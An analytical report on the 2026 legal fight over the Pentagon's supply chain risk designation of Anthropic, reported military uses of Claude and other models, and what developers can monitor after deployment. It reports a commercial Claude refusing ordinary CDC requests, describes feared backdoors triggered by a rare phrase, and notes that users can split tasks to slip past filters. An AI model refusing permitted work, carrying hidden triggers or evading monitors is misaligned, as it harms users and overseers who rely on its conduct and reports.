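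Hegseth had used two laws. The first, from 2010, lets him exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers a similar list of dangers that ends with "otherwise manipulate". Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under the 2018 law, so Anthropic sued both there and in California on 9 March. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief to the appeals court that it did not receive the determination itself until 19 March.

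### The California rulings

Lin had to decide whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process or gone beyond the 2010 law. On 26 March she issued a preliminary injunction blocking the president's order, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under that law while the case continued. Lin (2026) specified that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could lawfully switch to other suppliers.

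Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August, without a trial, because she found no real dispute about the important facts. Her ruling on speech relied heavily on the officials' own words. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation, and one of his reasons was that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the dispute became public, and concluded that the government wanted to make an example of the company.

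She also found that the 2010 law is aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the boycott.

The Pentagon also failed to follow the required procedure. Its rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was still negotiating with the company. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which less drastic measures he had considered and why they would not work, but he discussed none in the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees.

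However, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled in favor of several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. She also left every agency free to stop doing business with Anthropic by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court had the narrower question of whether the designation under the 2018 law was valid. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation while the case was pending. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war.

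On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Much of the case concerned the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress was worried about hostile states and other bad actors, so the law should cover only people with ill intent. The majority instead took the word to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. The court held that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a supplier that openly limits what the military can do with its product may count as a supply chain risk.

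The majority deferred considerably to the Pentagon on national security. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion as finding "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a risk. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, reasoning that the designation arose from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms, according to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

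Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". In her view, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considered unreasonable would be a supply chain risk under the majority's definition.

Henderson has the better argument on the text. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" both describe hostile acts, and it would be odd for Congress to end that list with a word that covers ordinary licence terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when the statute describes the threats Congress had in mind. However, another item on the list, "extract data", gives the majority some support because it doesn't necessarily involve malice.

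### Why the courts disagreed

The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. The 2010 law requires an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, and those terms are harder to apply to an open disagreement over a contract. After losing in California, the government relied on this distinction, telling the appeals court that the designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

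Lin was also reviewing more of the government's conduct, including the president's order and Hegseth's boycott, which the two men had announced in posts attacking the company's ideology. The appeals court was reviewing only the designation, for which the Pentagon had at least written a formal justification.

But neither point fully explains why the courts disagreed about speech. Both considered the same refusal and the same public quarrel. Lin concluded that the government would not have acted as it did if Anthropic had refused quietly, while the D.C. Circuit's majority concluded that the refusal itself was the cause.

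The judges also disagreed about how much Claude's unpredictability mattered. At the May hearing, Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" and Katsas said it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In California, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model, which would include the OpenAI and xAI models that replaced it.

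On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

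For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude, but Lin has ruled against the government-wide ban and the boycott. Neither case did much to delay Claude's removal from military systems. Lin's injunction let the Pentagon change suppliers, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force throughout. In September, after the original 180 days had run out, the Pentagon said the move was 90% complete and that it expected to finish by October.

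### What the filings disclosed

**Contract terms.** By January 2026, the usage policy for contractors supplying Claude to the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to the district court's ruling. The exceptions Anthropic announced in June 2024 did not cover malicious hacking, and it does not seem to have announced a later change. The Pentagon's terms had always included the limits on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

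The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025, three months before Anthropic announced it. The department had also given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. This undermines the later claim that Anthropic could not be trusted, since the same two limits were in place at the time.

The agencies' messages about removing Claude roughly indicate how far it had spread. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub", meaning a subcontractor. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Homeland Security cut off access. The messages show that the agencies had Claude or were preparing to block it, but not how much anyone had used it.

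The filings also gave a rare example of refusals hindering an agency's work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to fix the problem. The government later cited the episode as a reason for distrust, although Lin found no evidence that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution.

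**The government's fears.** Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought its limits had been crossed. He also warned of "hidden biases or backdoors". Anthropic replied with sworn evidence that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government's main fear then became that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version before delivering it.

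Once the government had conceded that Claude was no more of a black box than its competitors, its case depended mostly on trust. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. Circuit that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This worry is more reasonable than the fear of sabotage, since a military that builds its work around a model has cause to care whether the supplier will add restrictions next year. But the Pentagon could address it by choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, and it is a poor reason to ban a company from unrelated business.

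Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to March. Michael swore that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. In his memo, he described this as demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin treated it as an offer to make exceptions and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any wider role. Both descriptions could fit the same proposal, because a commander with minutes to decide may see a required call as a veto even if the company considers it flexible.

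Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here". The email is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage the armed forces.

The government also continued to work with the company. In April, senior White House officials discussed collaborating on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with uses in cybersecurity. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. The court file thus contains evidence that an intelligence agency began using a new Anthropic model weeks after the president had told every agency to stop, though this evidence comes from press reports and not a government document.

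### What the record leaves out

Most of what is missing from the California case is information that neither side needed to prove. The courts were deciding whether the government could exclude Anthropic, so nobody had to show what analysts had asked Claude, which commands had used it or what they had done with the answers. Sealing accounts for little of the missing information, since the government filed its entire administrative record (the documents behind its decision) on the public docket.

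Michael said that an Anthropic executive, talking to a contractor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The record does not name the executive or show whether the concern was ethical, legal or about Claude's abilities. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

Much of the rest comes from sworn declarations. A witness who lies in one risks prosecution, but both sides wanted to win and chose what to include. These statements are most reliable where the opponent could have contradicted them but did not. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, swore that the Pentagon and its suppliers test each new version of Claude before using it. The Pentagon would know if this was false, and it relied on the same description in its own argument.

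Michael's statements warrant more caution. On 17 March he swore that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His second declaration, a week later, did not repeat that claim. The D.C. Circuit's docket also lists a May letter in which the government updated statements in its brief and in a declaration, but the entry does not describe the changes.

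Anthropic's predictions of its losses are its least reliable evidence. It estimated that the measures would cut revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by "50–100 percent" and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The company had an interest in a high figure, and the injunction prevented anyone from finding out whether the estimate was right. The facts that Lin called "undisputed" also call for some caution, because the word means only that the other side offered no real evidence against them.

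### Will other suppliers speak up?

Several groups told Lin that the government's actions would silence others. Trade associations for government contractors said their members had lost contracts and feared similar treatment without any findings or process. A group of 38 employees of major AI companies said the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. The D.C. Circuit's ruling has probably added to the pressure. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, said the majority's interpretation made the 2018 law a "potentially coercive mechanism." Its members sell technology and have a financial interest in setting their own terms.

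The government says it acted because of Anthropic's terms, not its opinions. It told Lin that it would have found the same risk if the company had refused without speaking out, and pointed out that Anthropic "continues to speak freely" and had become more valuable. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends a similar distinction. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

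The distinction is sensible in principle, but a cautious supplier would have trouble relying on it. Michael's memo had counted statements to the press as a reason for the designation. When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

Suppliers can still talk about limits that the Pentagon has accepted, as OpenAI did with its red lines. A company that wants a limit the Pentagon rejects now has good reason to argue in private or give in, because under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, refusing to drop the limit may be enough to get the company excluded. Other suppliers' silence is only weak evidence that this is happening, since Google and xAI also disclosed little about their military terms before the dispute. But a company that gives in privately has no reason to sue, so its emails and contract terms would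 not appear in public court records.

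## What journalists have found about use in operations

The Anthropic court files do not show what anyone asked Claude to do in a particular operation. Outsiders know about that mostly from reporters, whose sources usually speak anonymously because the work is secret. Reporters have also obtained company records in a few cases.

News stories often describe two different uses of a model as using AI for targeting. An officer might ask the model to summarise forty intelligence reports about a compound, then decide whether to recommend it as a target. Or the officer might ask the model which of two hundred compounds to strike first. In the first case the officer makes the recommendation, though a summary that omits a crucial report can still get people killed.

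### The raid in Venezuela

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in an operation that included bombing several sites in Caracas. Six weeks later The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article that To Vima republished, that US forces had used Claude in the operation. Its sources, unnamed people familiar with the matter, said the military had got Claude through Palantir. No document about Claude's part in the raid has become public.

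The Journal did not describe what Claude did. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, but Axios soon found two sources of its own, according to *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid*. The claim that the Pentagon used Claude during the raid is therefore fairly well supported, unless the same people spoke to the Journal and Axios.

Anthropic would not comment on any specific operation, but said that all use of Claude had to comply with its usage policies. The Pentagon declined to comment. A senior administration official told Axios anonymously that Anthropic had asked whether its software was used in the raid, and that the question had caused "real concerns". The official was arguing at the time for reconsidering Anthropic's contract, which is a reason to treat this account with some caution. Emil Michael later gave a similar account in court.

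Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026), a summary of the Wall Street Journal's article, adds that the mission reportedly included "AI-enabled targeting" that helped with the bombing. The Wall Street Journal's article mentions both the bombing and Claude but does not connect them, so Claude might have helped choose the sites, or it might have translated Spanish documents the week before.

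### Claude and the targets in Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The Journal reported that US Central Command had used Claude anyway, and *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the uses as "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". "Target identification" could mean proposing a building to strike, or checking that a building in a photograph is the one named in a report.

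The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) carried part of a Washington Post story in which three people familiar with Maven said the system was helping with real-time targeting and prioritizing targets. Two of them said most parts of the military used Claude with Maven every day.

The Post's key sentence exists in two versions. In the version the blogger Reece (2026) copied on 4 March, two people said that "Maven, powered by Claude" had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. A week later, the Post printed almost the same sentence but credited only Maven, in a story that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The later story does not explain the difference. An editor may have trimmed the sentence, or the reporters may have learned that the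 first version gave Claude too much credit.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) supports the second version. It draws on the account of Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who divides American targeting into six steps:

1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets, and a list of places not to strike, such as schools.
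3. A "weaponeer" matches targets with weapons.
4. A lawyer advises on the consequences.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff write the orders for each unit.

On this account, Claude links Maven's other parts, several of which predate large language models, and makes them easier to operate. It does not recommend targets directly. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, likewise describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents for Maven, which can itself suggest targets.

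The best-supported reading is that Claude searched, summarised and connected information inside a system that recommended targets. Unnamed sources disagree on whether Claude made any of the recommendations itself. Even if it served only as an interface, it could still cause harm, because an analyst who relies on a model to find relevant records may never see the ones it leaves out.

Officials have confirmed less than this. Central Command acknowledged using a range of AI tools to manage data, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said on 11 March that the tools turned hours or days of work into seconds and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He named no product in the remarks the Post quoted. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment. Anthropic said in its lawsuit that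 the military had "reportedly" attacked Iran with the help of the company's tools, but its lawyers cited news stories for this, so the filing is not independent confirmation.

US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day and had struck 5,500 in total by 11 March. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude "suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one", which confuses the targets struck with those suggested. The Post's sources had described hundreds of suggestions, made during planning for the attack.

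### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile destroyed the Shajarah Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran said the strike killed more than 168 people, most of them schoolgirls (UN News, 2026). Iranian officials say it killed more than 175.

Satellite images show that the building was once part of a naval base but had been walled off and given separate entrances by early 2016. Images from 2017 show an outdoor play area. Eight munitions experts who reviewed a video for the Post thought it showed a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school. The US Navy has Tomahawks, and neither Iran nor Israel does. This physical evidence points strongly to an American strike on a building that was visibly no longer part of the base, but it includes nothing about software.

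Most of the rest comes from unnamed sources. One told the Post that the building was on an approved target list as a factory. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial military inquiry found US forces were probably responsible, and that the officials who prepared the target files appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence. The Los Angeles Times, as summarised by The Decoder, found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Colleagues missed the analyst's note, and the military's computer systems did not share information.

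Claude is unlikely to have been the first to propose the school as a target. The Pentagon began using Claude only in 2025, and a former senior defence official told the Post that the United States had been compiling Iranian targets for decades. The official would have been surprised if the school was not already among them. However, planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and another source did not know whether the school was one of them. Even if the school was already on the list, Maven may have ranked it, or Claude may have summarised its file when planners returned to it, but nobody has published evidence either way.

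Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blame the humans who built the target lists, which fits the other reporting. Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake. That is much less convincing, because a model that received only the outdated record would have repeated the mistake. Albergotti explains that software would have compared new and old images of the site only if a human reviewer had flagged it.

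Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow a question. A faster process can leave people less time to catch bad intelligence, even if AI did not create it. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have been rechecked, given the campaign's speed and scale. Reduced time for checking seems to be the most plausible way AI contributed to the deaths. Testing this would require knowing how long reviewers spent on the school's entry and how long they would have had without Maven.

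In June, Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the strike. He replied that "we don't know exactly how these models were used", but also that the principle of a human making the final decision "was obeyed here". The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) pointed out that he could hardly know whether the principle was obeyed without knowing how the models were used. Amodei may have meant that the Pentagon's normal procedure requires a human to approve each target. His statement that Anthropic doesn't know is credible, given how little the company can see of classified networks, but there is no visible basis for his assurance that the principle was obeyed.

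Not every retelling kept the uncertainty in its headline. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026) is an entry in a database of AI incidents, with a machine-written summary. The entry acknowledges that Claude's exact use is uncertain, but someone searching the database would see the headline first.

The US government has not accepted responsibility. In March, US officials told The New York Times that AI was probably not to blame, according to the journalist Karen Hao on Science Friday. President Trump said on 24 June, "I don't think it was us." In July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account, and the Pentagon answered that the investigation was continuing. By October the Pentagon planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre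 of Iranian Kids* (2026).

### Israel, Microsoft and OpenAI

Reporters had much better documents on Israel. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, used internal company data to show that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The military accessed OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The data it stored on Microsoft's servers doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024.

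+972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* used records from Israel's defence ministry and Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary to report that dozens of army units had bought Azure services and that Microsoft had given the military extensive access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft deepened relationship with Israel's military during Israel-Gaza war*, based on the same records, reports a 64-fold rise in the use of AI tools since September 2023. The two investigations used different baselines and perhaps different measures. Without the starting level, neither multiple shows how much the army used in total.

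The Associated Press data show heavy use of transcription, translation and OpenAI models, but not which OpenAI models or for which tasks. The evidence linking these tools to targeting comes from Israeli officers. One intelligence officer said the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, which staff could then check against the military's own targeting systems. Another described targeting mistakes that relied on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew, but did not say whose software had made them. The commercial models therefore seem to have processed intelligence while Israeli systems proposed targets, though a mistranslated phone call could still have affected who was proposed as a target.

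OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military, which can be true even if the military gets OpenAI's models through Microsoft. The military declined to answer detailed questions about commercial products. It said that AI helped its analysts find targets faster without losing accuracy, and that analysts examined each target independently.

In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) confirmed that it supplied the Israeli defence ministry with cloud and AI services, including translation. It said it had interviewed employees and reviewed documents, and had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

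That August, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had used Azure to store recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls a day. The report drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli military intelligence, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*. Microsoft opened a new review, and on 25 September withdrew some storage and AI services from the unit. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story in its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. He thanked The Guardian, whose sources "had information we could not access".

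Smith's statement is unusually strong confirmation because Microsoft was admitting something embarrassing. It also shows that a company's claim to have found "no evidence" can mean little when the company has not looked at the data. But Smith confirmed only the use of storage and unspecified AI services, which does not establish that an OpenAI model analysed the calls.

Unit 8200 moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first story, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft later changed its human rights policy, and the head of its Israeli subsidiary left in 2026. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* cites people familiar with the company's inquiry as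 saying that investigators had examined whether staff in Tel Aviv felt "conflicting loyalties". Some employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it.

### Chinese papers and tenders

Reporting on China relies less on leaks and more on public documents, such as research papers, patents and the military's requests for bids. In November 2024 Reuters described a paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of which belong to the Academy of Military Science, the armed forces' main research body. The researchers had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and answering military questions. They did not report that anyone had put it into service. Meta said any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised.

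Chinese military bodies have since turned to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that also publishes its models' weights. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they thought would take human planners 48 hours.

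A tender is good evidence that a military unit wants a product and expects to pay for it, but it does not show that the product arrived or worked. The papers are weaker evidence, because researchers seeking funding have reason to make a prototype sound ready. The Xi'an system compared battle plans, which is closer to recommending an action than ChatBIT's question-answering is, but it did so in simulation. None of these documents shows that Llama or DeepSeek was used in a real operation.

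### Which uses reach the press

Sources take risks when they talk to reporters, so they tend to do it over something that angers them or helps their side in a dispute. The story about Claude's use in Venezuela came out while the Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting over contract terms. Sources have little reason to risk a security clearance to reveal routine uses, such as a logistics office shortening a memo with Gemini. Counting news stories would therefore greatly overstate the share of military AI use that involves bombing.

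Reporters also concentrate on the worst outcomes. Of the thousands of strikes on Iran, they have reconstructed the one on the school in by far the most detail. They were right to investigate it, but a single strike can't show how often Maven's suggestions were wrong or how often reviewers rejected them. If a model's summary had led an officer to notice a school and cancel a strike, there would have been no damage to investigate and perhaps no story.

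Even with better sources, journalists might not be able to establish what a model did in a given strike, because the military may have no record of it. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, asked the US military about a man who died after its strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. A spokesperson replied that the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning.

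## What a developer can see once its model is deployed

The military could not tell Airwars whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. Any answer was probably in the logs, a computer system's automatic records of who asked for what and when. The software around a language model can log every question and answer. The developer's access to those logs depends on whose machines the model runs on and what the contract allows.

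### Four arrangements

A developer sees the most when customers use its own cloud service. Requests go to machines it controls or rents, so it can keep logs, change its filters at any time and suspend accounts. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, according to the ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. This access helps explain how Anthropic could describe in detail a Chinese state-sponsored group's misuse of its coding tool.

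Cleared staff at Amazon, Microsoft or Google run the machines in a classified cloud, and the logs normally stay on the classified network. These companies have disclosed little about what they record there. Microsoft's inquiry into Unit 8200 suggests that a cloud provider might not examine a customer's data even when it suspects misuse. Google is both a developer and a cloud provider, so its cleared staff could in principle see more of Gemini's use than Anthropic can see of Claude's use on Amazon's machines.

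When a model is built into a contractor's product, the contractor designs the software that records users' requests, and the developer may never deal with those users. Anthropic's role on Pentagon systems was limited to supplying the model to the department or its main contractor.

A customer can also run a model's weights on its own hardware, where it can leave out any filters or retrain the model to refuse less. If the model is openly released, as Llama is, the customer doesn't have to tell the developer. Meta said that the Chinese military had no permission to use Llama, but it could not switch off copies that researchers had already downloaded.

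The table shows the usual position under each arrangement. Where the companies have published nothing, the entries reflect how such systems normally work.

| Arrangement | Who holds the logs | Who can update filters | Who can cut off access | Can developer staff look? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own cloud | Developer; customer may keep copies | Developer | Developer | Yes, within the contract's privacy terms |
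| Classified cloud | Agency and cloud provider | OpenAI says it can; Anthropic says it cannot | Agency or cloud provider | OpenAI says cleared staff are involved; Anthropic has cleared staff but no access |
| Contractor's product | Contractor and agency | Contractor or agency | Contractor or agency | Only if the contractor and agency allow it |
| Customer's own hardware | Customer | Customer | Customer | Only if invited |

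Maven combines a contractor's product with a classified cloud, so Anthropic could see almost as little of how Claude was used there as Meta can see of how a downloaded copy of Llama is used. The main difference is that Anthropic knew roughly who its customer was and could refuse to supply the next version.

### One request inside Maven

Suppose an analyst asks Maven which of the past month's vehicle sightings near a depot suggest that a missile unit is preparing to move. Public descriptions of Maven explain the path this request would take, but not which logs anyone keeps. Each party could record the following:

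1. The analyst types the question. Palantir's software could record the analyst's account, the time, the wording and the part of the map on screen.
2. Palantir's AIP finds the relevant sightings and attaches them to the question. A record of which ones it attached would be especially useful after a mistake, because it would show whether the model ever received the report that mattered.
3. The cloud service passes everything to the model. The cloud provider could record the time, the length of the request and the version of the model, and perhaps the full text.
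4. A filter or monitor may check the text and record a score or a warning.
5. The model writes an answer. Answering doesn't change the model's weights, so the exchange survives only if the surrounding software saves it.
6. Maven shows the answer to the analyst. Palantir's software could record that the analyst then marked a vehicle as a target, but not whether the answer was the reason.

When Maven used Claude, Anthropic could not see any of these records. Maven's users now have ChatGPT and Grok. OpenAI might learn something at the fourth step if the safeguards it described in February cover Maven, but it does not seem to have said whether they do. xAI has disclosed almost nothing about its arrangements.

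The path is different on other systems. Suppliers, deployment methods and security levels vary across the Pentagon's networks, as Vincent reported in September. One official complained that GenAI.mil had no API, which lets other software send requests to a model, and that users could not build agents there. This limits what officials can do but makes the logs easier to interpret, because an agent may send a model hundreds of requests to carry out one instruction. A reviewer would have to piece those requests together to work out what the person wanted.

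### What Anthropic says it cannot do

In its appeal, Anthropic quoted sworn statements that once the military uses Claude through a partner's platform, Anthropic has no continuing access to the model and cannot "operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". Classifiers are filters that sort text into categories such as harmless and dangerous, and probes check a model's internal calculations for warning signs.

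Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Lin found that Anthropic cannot see the scores and that the monitor cannot block anything. Someone on the government's side may therefore have a record of which requests looked risky, but Anthropic cannot use it to check whether those requests broke its rules.

According to the sworn evidence, a deployed Claude model is fixed, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. Anthropic can replace it only by training a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud provider then test with prompts that resemble real work, comparing its answers with baseline results and human responses. The government offered no evidence against any of this, although Emil Michael's memo had warned that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Michael also mentioned an audit of Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or unintended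 intrusions, but the government did not claim that the audit had found any.

Anthropic says it can influence a model before deployment, which is consistent with the Pentagon's remaining fear that the company might tamper with a future model before delivery. According to Parloff's notes on a July hearing (*Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026), the government's lawyer argued that the military can take a rifle apart to check it but cannot do the same with a frontier model, and that each new version might contain a hidden restriction. The lawyer had a point, because a model that misbehaved only when it read a certain rare phrase would pass every test that left the phrase out. Anthropic's lawyer replied that all frontier developers have the same access to their own models, so the risk is a reason to test every supplier's models carefully rather than to single out one company.

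Scientific American reports that an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the raid in Venezuela had used Claude. Anthropic's lack of access may explain the question. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon he was unaware of any case in which the company's limits had obstructed a military operation, but this is only weak evidence that there were none, because Anthropic would have depended on someone else to tell it. For the same reason, it could not know whether anyone had ignored the limits.

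The sworn statements also cover only the arrangements for Claude on Pentagon systems in early 2026. They don't establish what Anthropic can see when a civilian agency uses the commercial version, or what access it has to government deployments of newer models such as Mythos.

### Can OpenAI verify its red lines?

OpenAI claims to have far more access. It said in February that its cloud deployment would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating classifiers. The two companies were describing different arrangements, so this does not contradict Anthropic's evidence. OpenAI complained about developers that rely mainly on usage policies, which is a reasonable description of Anthropic's approach to Claude Gov once it was deployed, although Anthropic had also trained the model to behave in certain ways.

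OpenAI's claim is harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's stated fears. Michael objected that Anthropic might interfere during a military operation, which it had no technical means of doing. If OpenAI's description is accurate, it runs filters that might be able to block an officer's request during an operation. Either the Pentagon let OpenAI have a power it had called intolerable for Anthropic to have, or OpenAI's power is smaller than it sounds. For example, the filters might only raise warnings, or OpenAI might need the government's approval to change them. An approval requirement would fit the limits on altering models in the June White House memorandum.

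OpenAI would also need to read the filters' results. On a classified network, a warning about a secret request would normally also be secret, so only cleared staff could read it, using systems that the government controls. OpenAI's checks would be independent only while the government let those staff in and showed them complete records. OpenAI made the claim the day after it reached the agreement, so it was describing a plan. It does not seem to have published any results since, not even a count of the requests its classifiers flagged.

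OpenAI has the right to terminate the contract but may not be able to switch the model off. OpenAI's post does not identify the cloud provider that would run the model or who controls the machines. If an agency or its cloud provider controls them, the model could keep answering until one of them removed it.

### What a filter cannot tell

A filter classifies a request mainly by its wording, and a lawful request can have the same wording as an unlawful one. An analyst might ask a model to list everyone who visited a certain house in March and where each of them went next. This is ordinary intelligence work if the house belongs to a foreign arms smuggler, but it may be the surveillance that OpenAI says it has ruled out if the owner is an American who organises protests. The filter might have the address, but probably not the court order, the source of the data or the visitors' nationalities.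 The restrictions in OpenAI's contract also depend partly on whether the surveillance is deliberate, which the analyst is unlikely to mention in the prompt.

Filters have a similar problem with autonomous weapons. A filter can check a request and the model's answer, but not how the answer is used. A request to rank five vehicles by threat looks the same whether an officer will study the ranking or a drone will act on it. A user can also split a large task into small requests, none of which looks suspicious.

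OpenAI could make its filters stricter, but they would block more legitimate work. Military documents discuss weapons and killing at length, which a filter designed for the public might flag as dangerous. The CDC had a similar problem with the commercial version of Claude.

Filters are more useful for catching crude violations and unusual patterns. Thousands of questions about home addresses in Ohio would stand out on a system meant for foreign intelligence. But someone would have to review the requests as a group, know what the system was for and be free to report the problem.

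### What cleared engineers can report

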